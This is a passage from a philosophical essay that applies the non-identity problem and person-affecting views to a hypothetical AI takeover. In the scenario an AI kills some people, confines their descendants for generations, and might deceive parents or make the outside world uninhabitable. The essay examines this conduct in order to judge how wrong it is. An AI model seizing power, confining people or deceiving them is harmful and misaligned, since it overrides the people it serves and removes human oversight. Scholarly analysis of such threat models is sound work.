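### Adding a third option

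Thornley cites eight philosophers, including Heyd, Boonin and Roberts, who accept the narrow verdict that we may create the worse-off person. Because they accept it, the verdict doesn't work as an objection against them, so Thornley adds an option to the case and calls the result Expanded Non-Identity.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Create Amy alone | 1 | never exists |
| Create Bobby alone | never exists | 100 |
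| Create both | 10 | 10 |

If our only options are to create Amy or to create Bobby, a narrow view permits either. Thornley argues that if we can also create both, anyone who holds a narrow view must accept at least one of three implausible results.

One possibility is that we may still create Amy alone. But creating both would be better for Amy, would add only a person with a good life, and would leave the two of them equal. It seems perverse to choose instead an option in which Amy, at 1, barely has a life worth living. The best defence of creating Amy alone is that it harms nobody but Amy, while creating both harms Bobby, in the sense that another available choice would have left him better off. He would have 10 when he could have had 100. Thornley seems right to answer that Bobby's loss is a reason to create Bobby alone but not a reason to create Amy alone, since he would have a good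 life at 10 and would not exist at all if we created only Amy.

Another possibility is that we are permitted to create both. Doing so would lower Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add Amy at 10, which even total utilitarianism forbids, since it reduces the total from 100 to 20. Person-affecting views owe much of their appeal to the thought that we should not make some people worse off just to create others. Their defender can reply that because we could have created Amy alone, Bobby's existence depended on our choice, so lowering his welfare is not like lowering that of someone who was going to exist anyway. Thornley answers that it is important not to make a particular person worse off, even if we could have chosen not to create him. If the defender's reply succeeded, a custodian that can forbid births could excuse almost any condition it planned for the children it allows. On the sweeping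 reading of his view, Heyd would have to accept both results, since neither Amy nor Bobby would have any claim on the choice.

The remaining possibility is that we must create Bobby alone. This answer is odd because adding an option we should not take makes it wrong to do something that was permissible before. Thornley compares it to an old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. When the waiter returns to say there is also cherry, Morgenbesser changes his order to blueberry.

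A defender of narrow views has a fair reply to the joke. Adding cherry pie to the menu changes nothing about the apple, but adding the option to create both people gives Amy a complaint. If we create her alone, she can now say that we could have given her 10, which was not true when our only alternative was to create Bobby. Boonin's treatment of a case from Roberts, who criticises him in *Why Wear Blinders?* for ignoring morally important facts about what else was possible, also supports this reply. A man called Warren has a sperm and an egg in a dish moments before fertilisation. He can throw them away, leave them alone to become a healthy child called Percy, or add a chemical that will impair Percy. He adds the chemical, but would otherwise have thrown them away, so he seems not to have made Percy worse off. Boonin splits the act into two choices. The first, not to leave the dish alone,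 leads Warren to add the chemical and so makes Percy worse off than he would have been.

Under the same method, creating Amy alone would be wrong, because ruling out creating both leads to her living at 1 instead of 10. Creating both would also be wrong, because ruling out Bobby's better life leads to his living at 10 instead of 100, so the only permissible choice would be to create Bobby alone.

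Thornley replies that Amy's complaint cannot explain why we should create Bobby. If we create only Bobby, Amy never lives, so being able to offer her a better life has become a reason not to create her. We cannot be creating Bobby for his own sake either, or we would also have had to create him when the only options were Bobby at 100 and Amy at 1. If we must create him for nobody's sake, the natural explanation is that his life at 100 is the best outcome. But it was also the best outcome in the two-option case, where a narrow view permits creating Amy.

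Something similar could happen under custody if people's existence did not depend on who met whom. Suppose a custodian has two sets of ten frozen embryos. It can raise only the first set, in confinement, with welfare of 30 each, or only the second set, in freedom, with welfare of 80 each. A narrow view permits either. Now suppose it can also raise both sets in a looser confinement, with welfare of 35 each. The first set would gain 5 each, ten more people would have decent lives, and total welfare would be 700, still less than the 800 from raising only the second set. A narrow theorist who chooses the third of Thornley's results would have to hold that adding this option, which the custodian ought not to choose, obliges it to raise the second set in freedom.

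An ordinary takeover offers nothing like this. The woman in the bunker and the people of the free future have different ancestors, and no policy open to the AI would have created both. The narrow theorist can therefore still consistently hold that the woman's welfare counts neither for custody nor for freedom. Requiring Bobby alone is also the easiest of the three results to accept, since it makes nobody worse off and leaves nobody with a mediocre life. But accepting it means agreeing that we must sometimes create a person with welfare of 100 rather than a different person with welfare of 1, even though the worse-off person would have had a good life and the better-off person has no claim to be created. Anyone who agrees to that will find it difficult to explain why the gap between 80 and 30 gives no reason to prefer the free future.

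## Can harm to the people alive at the takeover explain what is wrong with custody?

Harm to the people alive at the time is enough to show that a typical takeover is wrong. The AI kills some of them, confines the rest, and deprives all of them of the future they would have had. They would all have existed without the takeover, so the non-identity problem does not arise for them. In the worked example, the ten existing people together lose 300 under custody and 600 in extinction, which is enough to rank the free future above custody and custody above extinction.

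Thornley, who rejects person-affecting views, notes that people widely agree that the interests of existing people give us some reason to reduce extinction risk. Someone might try to avoid the non-identity problem by basing the whole case against custody on these interests. This existing-people account clearly explains part of what seems wrong with custody, but it may not explain all of it.

### Bostrom's calculations for people alive today

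The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, has worked out in detail what follows if only existing people count. His subject is when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between launching it now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the chance of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

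(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the assumption about medicine. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers letting people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. On his formula, the best delay is then 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to about 19%. Another year would cut it by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes during that year, so waiting longer is not worthwhile. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months.

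The best delay in this model is typically less than ten years, though other assumptions can make it much longer. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of only 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people also discount future benefits by 3% a year, the best delay is 29 years.

Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. He excludes considerations he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds, and he does not count future generations. According to a note at the head of an online version, he left the impersonal analysis for later work, which "might never get done". He also cites his 2003 paper, in which he concluded that on an impersonal view even very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely.

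The 97% threshold is for extinction. He notes in passing that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher, plausibly even 100% on his assumptions, because such an AI might not kill everyone. He does not model what life under such an AI would be like, but his method extends easily to custody. Suppose a takeover is certain, half of existing people die in it, and the custodian gives the survivors 1,400-year lives that are a tenth as good, year for year, as life is now. The average existing person then gets the equivalent of 70 ordinary years instead of 40.

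These figures are optimistic about custody, since an AI with only a faint regard for people might not rejuvenate them. But they show that a takeover need not leave existing people worse off than if nobody had built the AI. It still leaves them far worse off than if the AI had given them the same medicine and left them free. The existing-people account could therefore imply that the AI did wrong by taking over, but that the developers who knowingly built it did not.

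In *Full speed ahead!*, a hostile response to Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom objects to its "single-minded focus on people alive today". He acknowledges that Bostrom states the restriction openly, but holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first. One of Bostrom's footnotes shows how much the restriction leaves out. He says the chance of extinction in his model could be read more generally as the expected fraction of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. But the second outcome leaves about 240 million survivors, who could have children, while the first will probably leave nobody.

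In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that makes them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. He asks whether that would be bad. If only the interests of existing people matter, and they are glad of their choice, it would be an improvement.

### Three test cases

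A variation on the worked example separates the effects on existing people from those on everyone after them. Each generation again has ten people, and the numbers are welfare per person.

| Future | Existing people | Later people | Total loss to existing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free future | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Custody for one generation of descendants | 50 | 30, then 80 | 300 |
| Custody for a thousand generations | 50 | 30 | 300 |
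| Only descendants confined | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Extinction | 20 | none | 600 |
| Extinction, then recreation | 20 | 30 | 600 |

In the first case, only the length of custody varies. The custodian might withdraw after one generation of descendants, so that everyone conceived later lives freely at a welfare level of 80, or it might stay for a thousand generations, about 25,000 years. Existing people lose 30 points each either way. On this account, the longer custody is therefore no more objectionable, although on an impersonal view each further generation in custody adds 500 points to the loss. If existing people could secure the shorter custody by giving up one point of welfare in total, the account implies that they should refuse.

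In the second case, the AI treats existing people perfectly. Everyone conceived before the takeover keeps every liberty and lives at 80, while the AI confines everyone conceived afterwards from birth. The account gives no grounds for objecting to this.

Objecting to custody by adding up everyone's welfare leads to the repugnant conclusion, and we cannot say that the confined people are worse off than they would otherwise have been. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the challenge for anyone who judges acts by their consequences is to find a theory that explains the wrong without relying on total welfare or on the claim that someone is made worse off. Parfit called this missing theory "Theory X".

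In the third case, the AI kills everyone but keeps humanity's genetic data. A thousand years later it grows new people from the data, and their descendants live in confinement at 30. On this account, the outcome is as bad as permanent extinction, because existing people die at the same moment in both. (If the new lives were not worth living, there would be a separate reason not to create them.) Recreation would still be as bad as extinction if the AI set the new people free and they lived at 80.

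Some philosophers would accept this. In *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem*, Heyd (2009) writes that "there are no crimes against humanity; only crimes against humans." He is answering Parfit, who held that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing all of it is much greater than the difference between killing no one and killing 99%, because extinction would prevent all the happiness and progress that could have followed. Heyd replies that after extinction there would be nobody for whom that loss could be bad. He thinks humanity's voluntary collective suicide would be less of a crime than murder, if it were a crime at all.

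Heyd's reply makes it easier to accept that recreation is no better than extinction. Creating new people does nothing for the dead, and someone might reasonably think that an AI that murders eight billion people has not acted any better if it then creates more. It is harder to accept that it makes no difference whether the new people live in confinement or in freedom. Someone can think freedom is better without thinking that human history is valuable in itself.

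### What existing people want for their children

Existing people care what happens to their children, and a defender of the account can count that concern as part of the parents' own interests. Confining the descendants is then a loss to their parents, even in the second case.

Bostrom does discuss concern for other people. A grandmother might want superintelligence later than would suit her, for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want it sooner than would suit them, for hers. He suggests that such preferences could be "roughly a wash" overall. That is plausible among people alive at the same time, but people not yet conceived can't care about us in return, so nothing offsets our concern for them. Bostrom recognises in a footnote that people may have preferences about future generations, but he leaves these out of his calculations.

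Haggstrom objects to this because he does care about future generations. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly says that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that counting quality-adjusted life years leaves out both wishes.

The parents' loss remains despite the non-identity problem. A woman who hopes that her children will be free usually means whichever children she has. Heyd denies that an act can harm "my future child", understood as whoever fits that description, because a description has no interests. But the hope is the mother's, and she exists with or without the takeover, so she can be worse off if it is disappointed.

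It is less clear what kind of loss this is. If the harm to her is distress, the custodian can prevent it by lying to her or by starting the confinement after she dies. If the harm is that what she wanted does not happen, she can be harmed without ever finding out. Philosophers disagree about whether an event you never hear of, perhaps centuries after your death, can make your life go worse. If it can, the account can distinguish recreation from extinction in the third case, because some of the people the AI kills would have hoped that humanity would continue. Many of them would also have hoped that it would continue in freedom.

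Even so, this concern cannot make the objection much stronger as custody lasts longer. Suppose each existing person loses 30 points directly, plus 4 because the first generation of descendants lives in custody, 2 because the second does, 1 because the third does, and so on, halving each time. Each person's total loss is then 34 points if custody lasts one generation and just under 38 if it lasts a thousand. The loss grows by only about an eighth when a thousand times as many people are confined.

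A person's concern for future generations can extend indefinitely without fading. Someone who has spent her life working for self-government may care as much about the fortieth generation as the second. But what happens to those generations can only affect her own welfare so much. If she lost 4 points for each of a thousand generations, she would lose 4,000, when her whole life in the free future is worth 80.

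The objection would also depend on the attitudes of people who are not confined. A persuasive enough AI could convince parents that confinement is good for children, and the parents' loss would then shrink or vanish even though the children's lives stayed the same. Most parents would say they object to the confinement because of what it does to the children, so it would be odd if the children's condition were bad because their parents object to it.

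### Spill-over and the broken glass

Confining the descendants might also harm other people who would have existed anyway. Suppose the custodian forbids descendants to study medicine, and an old woman conceived before the takeover dies because there is no doctor to treat her. The restriction applies only to the descendants, but she can complain that it made her worse off. If machines treated her just as well as a doctor would have, the restriction would not harm her in this way.

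The broken glass in the wood is another example of spill-over, because it might injure a neighbour's child who would have existed anyway. According to a review of *Harming Future Persons*, the anthology that contains Heyd's chapter, the glass in Parfit's version instead cuts the first child of the person who left it. The child was conceived that same evening, and leaving the glass changed the time of conception by a few seconds, so this child would not have existed if the person had not left the glass.

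In his chapter, Heyd discusses Melinda Roberts's version of the glass example, in which the glass is in a garden and might cut the owner's children or the neighbours'. He accepts that leaving it there is wrong. He thinks the non-identity problem arises only if leaving the glass leads to the injured child's conception, so a neighbour's child can still complain of the cut.

For a time after a takeover, the custodian's treatment of the descendants can still harm people who were already alive, as well as the few early descendants who would have been born anyway. Within a few generations, however, these people will have died, and almost everyone whom the confinement could affect will owe their existence to the takeover. Any aliens elsewhere would presumably have existed regardless, but it is hard to see what they lose if humans cannot leave a bunker.

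Heyd has other ways to criticise a choice that harms nobody. He says that the decision of Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl to have a child may reflect badly on her character, go against her own interests, or burden society. The last two criticisms are of little use against an AI custodian two centuries after the takeover. Taking power presumably served the AI's interests, and the only society it could still burden consists of people who would not otherwise exist. We might still criticise the AI's character, but that criticism does not depend on harm to existing people.

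### How far overlapping generations extend the objection

Generations overlap. A girl conceived the day before the takeover might live for 110 years, alongside four generations of descendants. This makes the second test case harder to bring about than it appears in the table. An AI that confines every child conceived after a certain date can hardly leave the children's parents and older siblings at 80, unless it deceives them or keeps the children out of sight. So in practice, the existing-people account would usually give some grounds for objecting during the first century or so.

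The overlap could last much longer if the custodian extended lives. If life expectancy were 1,400 years, as Bostrom has it, and the death rate were constant, more than a third of the people who survived the takeover would still be alive 1,400 years later, after 56 generations of descendants. These survivors could still care about the people born around them and suffer from spill-over. A custodian that let the survivors die at the usual age would face fewer such complaints about its treatment of later generations, although it would have done more harm to existing people.

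Linking generations in a chain does little to extend the objection. The idea is that what happens to the grandchildren matters to the children, and what happens to the children matters to existing people. If the chain only passes concern back to existing people, that concern weakens at each link, and the sum is much like the one that rose from 34 to 38. If each generation is instead supposed to have a complaint of its own, the argument fails almost immediately. A man conceived ten years after the takeover may be miserable about his daughter's confinement, but without the takeover neither of them would have existed, so his misery does not make him worse off than he would have been.

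He is in a better position to object to what the custodian does later. If it could release his daughter tomorrow and does not, both of them are worse off than if it had, because by then both exist. People in every generation can object in this way, however long custody lasts, but they are objecting to being kept confined, and the AI could have seized power without then keeping people confined. In the third test case, nobody could raise this objection before the first of the recreated people. Nobody is alive on both sides of the thousand-year gap, so the new people's confinement could harm someone alive at the takeover, and give her grounds to object, only if events after her death can make her life go worse.

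## Does the custodian harm descendants after they are born?

A descendant's existence does not depend on anything the custodian does after her conception. If the custodian could release a thirty-year-old woman from a bunker but keeps her there, it makes her worse off, just as a jailer makes a prisoner worse off by ignoring an order to release him. The non-identity problem does not arise for that decision or for any later decision to keep her confined.

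### The slave child's parents and his owner

Philosophers usually discuss Kavka's slave child case as a puzzle about the parents. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a couple accepts $50,000 to conceive a child, Harry, and signs a binding contract to hand him over to a wealthy man at birth. Harry suffers as a slave, but his life is worth living. Kavka calls the couple's conduct outrageous, but it is hard to say how it made Harry worse off, since he would very probably not have existed if they had refused.

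Harry's parents sign the contract before he is conceived, but everything else happens afterward. Once he is born, they could still keep him and return the money, so they make him worse off by handing him over. A court that enforced the contract would harm him too. His owner could then free him on any day of his life, and harms him by not doing so. So we can object to nearly everything that happens to Harry without solving the non-identity problem.

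Harm after birth does not explain what is wrong with the signing itself. Suppose the owner dies the day before the birth and Harry grows up free. The couple have harmed nobody, but most people would still think it outrageous that they signed. Some philosophers explain this by appealing to Harry's rights, which could be violated even if he is no worse off.

The takeover corresponds to the signing, and continued confinement corresponds to what Harry's owner does. Under custody, the same AI may be responsible for both. It could argue that its conduct since the takeover should be judged as a single policy, which has made no descendant worse off. This fits Tomlin's point that a set of acts can be worse for no one even though each act in it is worse for someone. But Harry's owner could make the same argument if the contract had been his idea, and it would give him no reason to keep Harry for another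 day. Boonin's method of splitting a compound act into separate choices also supports judging continued confinement separately from the takeover.

### What release would be worth

In the worked example, each of the ten descendants has a life at 30 if the custodian keeps them confined. Suppose this would rise to 70 if it freed them at birth, still short of the 80 in the free future because the AI has used up some of what free people would have had. Continued custody then deprives each descendant of 40 points and the group of 400. If the loss builds up evenly over an eighty-year life, a descendant loses half a point for each year of confinement, and one released on her fortieth birthday ends up with 50.

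A complaint about harm after birth covers cases where harm to existing people cannot explain why the confinement is wrong, such as when the custodian confines only the descendants, or kills everyone and later grows new people in confinement. Each generation also has its own complaint, even if custody lasts a thousand generations.

The custodian has refused to release each of a thousand generations in turn, and each generation has lost 400 as a result. These losses should not be added together and charged to the custodian as a single loss of 400,000, because no single decision would have prevented all of them for those people. If the custodian had freed the first generation, different people would have been born from then on.

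The custodian might reply that it is merely declining to help, which is a reasonable answer to a descendant who complains that it has not given her a star of her own. Otsuka, in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, argues that it matters morally whether someone is worse off than she could have been. If being worse off in this way were enough for a serious complaint, she would have one about the star too, so we also need an account of what the custodian owes her. A locked door is an easier case because the custodian has to keep it locked, using force to stop her from doing something she could otherwise do for herself.

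### Wrongs done after slavery

Philosophers have made a similar argument about reparations for slavery in the United States. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* describes a "harm argument" that slavery began an unbroken chain of harms that still affects black Americans. Critics object that black Americans' present disadvantages may have other causes, that the slaveholders are dead, and that today's black Americans cannot ask to be as well off as they would have been without slavery, because without it they would not exist.

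Robert Fullinwider answers the first two objections by blaming governments after 1865 for failing to protect the equal citizenship that the constitution newly promised. He argues that if they had protected it vigorously, the legacy of slavery would have faded considerably by now, if not wholly. This does not yet answer the objection about existence, because the policies of the 1870s also affected who was born afterwards.

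The encyclopedia addresses that objection with an example. Tom and Beulah are freed slaves. Both before and after Beulah conceives their daughter Eulah, the government stops them from voting or going to school and pays them nothing for the years of slavery. Because her parents remain poor and uneducated, Eulah grows up poor and uneducated too. She cannot say that slavery or the government's conduct before her conception made her worse off, since she would not have existed without them. But if the government had changed course the day after she was conceived, she would have had a better life. Her claim is for what she lost through the wrongs committed after her conception.

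This argument relies on the idea that failing to repair an injury is a new wrong. Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, attributes this idea to Bernard Boxill and George Sher, who developed it separately. Suppose you break my arm and owe me $100. If I spend a month in pain because you won't pay, you may owe me another $1,000.

One difficulty is that the government owed its debt to Tom and Beulah. If somebody fails to repay me and my daughter misses her piano lessons as a result, she is worse off, but it is not obvious that my debtor owes *her* anything. The encyclopedia relies on a principle that wrongdoers must make good the damage their wrongs cause to others, which seems too broad without some limit. Another difficulty, raised by Sher (2004), is how far back such claims can reach once we allow redress for wrongs committed ten or twenty generations ago. Eulah's son would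 need to show that the government's failure to compensate her after his conception made him worse off, and his children would need to show the same about its failure to compensate him after theirs.

*The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations*, by an opponent of reparations, argues that slavery did not harm the descendants of slaves. But it sets aside harms that did not result from enslavement, so it leaves open some claims about what governments did later.

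A descendant under custody has an easier case to make than Eulah does. The government harmed Eulah through her parents, but the custodian confines each descendant directly, so the descendant does not need to trace a chain of harms back to the takeover. The slaveholders died long ago, while the same AI might still be in charge after two centuries. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022) describes Boxill's simplest example, in which a thief has to return a stolen bicycle to its owner. After two centuries of custody, the AI would still have the power it took, although the people it took that power from would be dead.

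Descendants might also inherit their ancestors' claim to compensation. On the inheritance argument for reparations, freed slaves were entitled to compensation that nobody paid, and the right to it passed to their heirs like other property. An heir does not have to show that slavery made her worse off, so the argument avoids the non-identity problem. Critics ask whether the freed people and their descendants would have kept the money. They also object that it is unfair to make innocent people pay. One reply in the encyclopedia, drawn from John Locke, is that the victim can take what he is owed from the wrongdoer's estate, so the wrongdoer's children inherit less. The unfairness objection does not apply to a custodian that is still in power, because the wrongdoer itself would pay.

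But an inherited claim covers only what existing people lost, not the descendants' own confinement. In the worked example, that loss is 300 points, regardless of how many heirs there are or how they live. The same opponent of reparations also raises the problem of offsets, which are amounts subtracted from the compensation due. A custodian that had fed its captives for two centuries could claim large offsets.

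Release alone may not be enough to give the descendants lives at 70. Fullinwider seems to accept that the United States still owed something to the Japanese Americans it had interned during the Second World War after it released them and protected their rights. Slavery also prevents people from developing skills and habits they would have developed in freedom. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass thought that freed slaves would readily recover if they got justice, while the clergyman Alexander Crummell worried more about lasting damage. Suppose release alone would bring the descendants to 50, and release with schooling, land and medicine would bring them to 70. A custodian that only released them would then leave each of them 20 worse off than if it had also provided that help.

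The custodian might instead claim that freedom would make the descendants worse off. *Why the Comparative Utility Argument is a Red Herring* separates the non-identity problem from the much bolder claim that slavery helped the descendants of slaves, and points out that many answers to the first do not refute the second. Under custody, the equivalent claim might be true. If the custodian's medicine keeps people alive for centuries and nobody outside could provide it, people who left might die far younger. Keeping them would then make them no worse off than releasing them without it. But the custodian could presumably free them and keep supplying the medicine, so it would have to show that they would be worse off even then.

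### Animals bred for the table

Farmers keep billions of animals that would never have existed if nobody wanted to eat them. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen joked that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon. Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, called this defense of meat-eating "the logic of the larder". He replied that it compares existing with not existing, and that only someone who already exists can make the comparison.

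McMahan gives a different reply in *Eating Animals the Nice Way* (2008). He considers farms that give animals good lives and kill them painlessly. Even if such an animal would not have existed without the farm, it now exists and has an interest in continuing to live. The farmer has to weigh that interest against what people gain by eating the animal, even though he caused it to exist. Similarly, a descendant has an interest in leaving the bunker, and the custodian cannot dismiss that interest by pointing out that she exists because of the takeover.

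McMahan also imagines animals with genes that make them drop dead at the age when their meat is best. Nobody kills them or could have saved them. A custodian could similarly engineer descendants who cannot breathe the air outside, or boil the oceans before it allows any births. Once the descendants exist, it could not free them, and keeping them in the bunker would not make them worse off than they would be outside.

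An objection that relies entirely on what happens after conception implies that a custodian that destroys the outside world is less to blame than one that only keeps the descendants locked in. That is hard to accept. Blaming the AI for boiling the oceans raises the non-identity problem again, because it did so before the descendants were conceived and they would not have existed otherwise. How much the objection covers therefore depends on what the custodian can still undo.

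### Complaints that backfire

Now suppose the custodian is deciding whether to allow any births at all, and knows that it could later release whoever is born.

| The custodian's option | Ten descendants |
|---|---|
| Allow no births | never exist |
| Allow births, then confine | 30 each |
| Allow births, then release | 70 each |

Thornley's *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* describes Joe Horton's theory of when somebody can object to an act. You can complain about an act if you exist, did not consent to it, and would have been better off under an available alternative. Your complaint is *reasonable* only if the alternative also meets three conditions. It must give the people who now exist more total welfare than the act does. It must give the people who would exist under it more total welfare than the act gives those who now exist. And,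 roughly, nobody else may have a reasonable objection to it. According to the theory, we should do only what nobody can reasonably object to.

The confined descendants meet these conditions. Release would be better for each of them, it would raise their total from 300 to 700, and none of them could reasonably object to it. Confinement is therefore wrong under Horton's theory. But under the same theory, the custodian may avoid the complaint by preventing all births, since people who never exist cannot object.

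Horton calls this kind of result "the problem of backfiring complaints", in which people's complaints can make it wrong to create them even though they would have good lives. If release were impossible, the theory would permit the custodian to create descendants at 30. Once release is possible, creating and confining them becomes wrong, and a custodian determined never to release anyone can comply only by letting humanity die out. The descendants' complaint was that they could have had 70, but this response leaves them with no lives at all. Thornley makes a similar point about narrow views, asking for whose sake we would be avoiding such a life.

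A partial answer is to judge the custodian's decisions separately. Allowing a birth does not make the child worse off, but later refusing to release her does. Her complaint is then a reason to release her, not a reason to prevent her conception. This answer works less well if the custodian already knows that it will never release her. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should consider its own future wrongdoing when deciding what to do now. If it should, the custodian may have a reason to allow no births.

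A cruder theory, on which complaints count against creating people but good lives don't count in favour of it, would condemn almost any decision to have children. Suppose two children will live on a space station and only one can have the cabin with a window. If the girl gets it, her welfare is 100 and the boy's is 99. If the boy gets it, the numbers are reversed. Whichever child goes without can complain that the other choice would have been better for them, so on this theory the custodian ought to create neither. Thornley describes a case with these numbers and points out that anyone expecting twins is in much the same position. Horton's version avoids this result because total welfare is 199 whichever child gets the cabin.

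The complaint also depends on who could have done better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an enslaved couple who cannot escape and whose child would certainly be enslaved. It seems implausible that they do wrong by having the child. On Horton's theory, the child has no complaint against them because they could not have given that child freedom. Parents under custody are in the same position, and their children's complaint is against the custodian.

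The conclusion might be different if the AI itself counts as a person with welfare. Releasing the descendants raises their welfare by 400 points. If it lowered the custodian's welfare by more than that, Horton's condition about total welfare would not be met, and the descendants' objection would not be reasonable. On this theory, an AI that cared enough about keeping people confined could be entitled to do it. Most people would reject that, which suggests that a captive's complaint should not depend on how much her captor wants to keep her.

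### Regimes that change who is born

The custodian will also make decisions that affect both how people live and which people are born. Suppose it must choose next year's rules for the bunker. Strict rules give the next generation lives at a welfare level of 30, and lenient rules give them lives at 50. The two sets of rules have different working hours, which affects who is born. A woman conceived under the strict rules cannot say that choosing them made her worse off. She can complain only if the custodian keeps them in force after her conception, when it could switch to the lenient rules without affecting who she is.

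Complaint-based theories have trouble with choices of this kind. In one of Thornley's cases, we can create Amy alone at welfare level 1, Amy and Bobby together at 49 each, or Bobby alone at 100. Horton's theory rules out creating both, because Bobby could reasonably object that he might have had 100. It permits creating Amy alone at 1, because the only option better for her is creating both, to which Bobby could object. The theory would therefore permit a custodian that controlled births to create one person whose life is barely worth living, but not two people with much better lives.

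Abelard Podgorski's rival theory measures the strength of each complaint and lets the good lives of people who would not otherwise exist offset it. When the custodian's only options are to prevent all births, confine the descendants or release them, Podgorski's theory, like Horton's, forbids confining them and permits preventing all births. But it goes wrong in another case. Suppose we can either create Amy with welfare 100, or create Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2. Podgorski's theory sensibly forbids creating both, because Amy loses 100 and Bobby's life offsets only 2 of that. But if we can also create Bobby alone at 1, the theory permits creating both. Adding an option that is slightly worse for Bobby has made it permissible to create Amy at 0 instead of 100.

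*Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell 2026) still lists the avoidance of improvable good lives among the main challenges for theories that explain wrongness by harm. These difficulties arise when the custodian decides who will exist, so they don't affect the basic complaint of someone who already exists and whom the custodian could release tomorrow.

### Developers' responsibility

The developers who risk a takeover do so before any of the descendants are conceived, and they lose their power when the takeover happens. Unlike Harry's parents, they have no later chance to refuse to hand over a child. But they may have foreseen that the AI would confine people for generations.

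Could they be responsible for that confinement without having made any descendant worse off? *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (Hurley and Weinberg 2015) draws an analogy with negligence law. If I carelessly pollute your drinking water, I am liable for the foreseeable injuries whether or not you existed at the time. Hurley and Weinberg think the same holds in morality, even if you would never have existed without my careless act. Extending the analogy to that case requires that people can be wronged without being made worse off overall.

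It would be awkward to excuse developers simply because their decisions affected who was born, since we could then hardly ever hold anyone responsible for harming people in the distant future. Suppose the developers could have spent another month training the AI to release people after two centuries. The delay would have meant different people in custody by then, but almost any precaution has this effect over such a long time. Even checking the tank of nuclear waste would probably have made Parfit's lazy technician late home and so changed who was born later. Parfit therefore has to stipulate that the same people would have been born anyway.

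Hurley and Weinberg do not set a standard of care, but they think it should depend partly on whether someone could easily have done better for future people. Developers who ignored an easy precaution would then be more culpable than developers who had no safer option. Their culpability would also depend on how foreseeable custody was. A company that had publicly warned about takeover could not plausibly claim that it had never considered the possibility, though it might have thought extinction much more likely than centuries of confinement.

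Developers who took the risk of building a powerful AI cannot put all the blame on it for what it chose to do after the takeover. A person who sells a kitchen knife is usually not responsible for a stabbing, but these developers are more like someone who leaves a tiger's cage open, because the danger of building a powerful AI is precisely that it might act on its own aims.

The custodian might be like a tiger, which can harm people but does not wrong them. On Hurley and Weinberg's account, wronging someone involves violating her claims on you and treating her as a thing, which presumably requires an ability to recognise such claims and act on them. An AI that negotiates with human allies, makes promises and understands why people object to confinement seems to have much of this ability, even if it does not care about the objections. A human who understood other people's claims and ignored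 them would not usually be excused for lack of concern, though philosophers disagree about psychopaths. It is also disputed whether an agent has to be conscious to do wrong, and whether an AI could be conscious.

If the custodian cannot wrong anyone, its builders bear more of the blame for the confinement. The descendants still lose 40 each, and anyone who could open the door, such as another AI, would have just as strong a reason to do so.

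## How do wide person-affecting views judge custody?

If the custodian released its ten descendants at birth, they would have lives at 70 and little to complain about in how it treated them afterwards. The people of the free future would have had lives at 80. *Wide person-affecting views* count this shortfall against the takeover, even though none of the descendants could have lived in the free future. If the descendants stay confined, their lives are at 30, and these views count the larger shortfall from 80 against the takeover.

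Philosophers use "wide" in two senses. Thornley calls a view wide if it requires us to create the better-off person when we must create one of two people, but doesn't require us to create a happy person when we could create nobody. Parfit's *Wide Principle*, from the paper he left unfinished when he died in 2017, compares outcomes. An outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less, and a life worth living counts as a benefit to the person who gets it. Thornley lists Parfit's paper among the wide views, but it fits Thornley's definition badly. Parfit thought it would be wrong for everyone to choose thousand-year lives without children, because humanity's survival would be so much better for the people who came later.

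In either sense of "wide", the descendants' condition makes custody worse than the free future. The two senses can differ when the free future is no longer possible and the choice is between custody and extinction. The descendants' lives at 30 then count in favour of custody on Parfit's principle, but not on a view that is wide in Thornley's sense. On such a view, the case for custody must rest on existing people, who have 50 under custody and 20 in extinction.

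### The next generation, whoever they are

Parfit imagines a woman called Clare who can conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. He grants that conceiving now would be worse for "her child" in the sense of whoever turns out to be Clare's child. Philosophers call a claim of this kind *de dicto*, and a claim about a particular individual *de re*. For example, "The mayor earns more than last year" can be true *de dicto* if a town elects a new mayor on a higher salary, even if no individual has had a pay rise.

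Caspar Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, uses this sense to explain what is wrong with creating the worse-off child. According to Thornley, Hare argues that we should create the better-off child because creating the other would be worse, *de dicto*, for our child.

To apply this to custody, we need a description that fits people in both futures, such as "the first generation born after the takeover date". That generation has a welfare level of 80 in the free future and 30 under custody, so the takeover is worse for it, *de dicto*, by 50 per person. If humanity goes extinct, nobody fits the description, so there is nothing to compare and the descendants' lives don't count in favour of custody over extinction.

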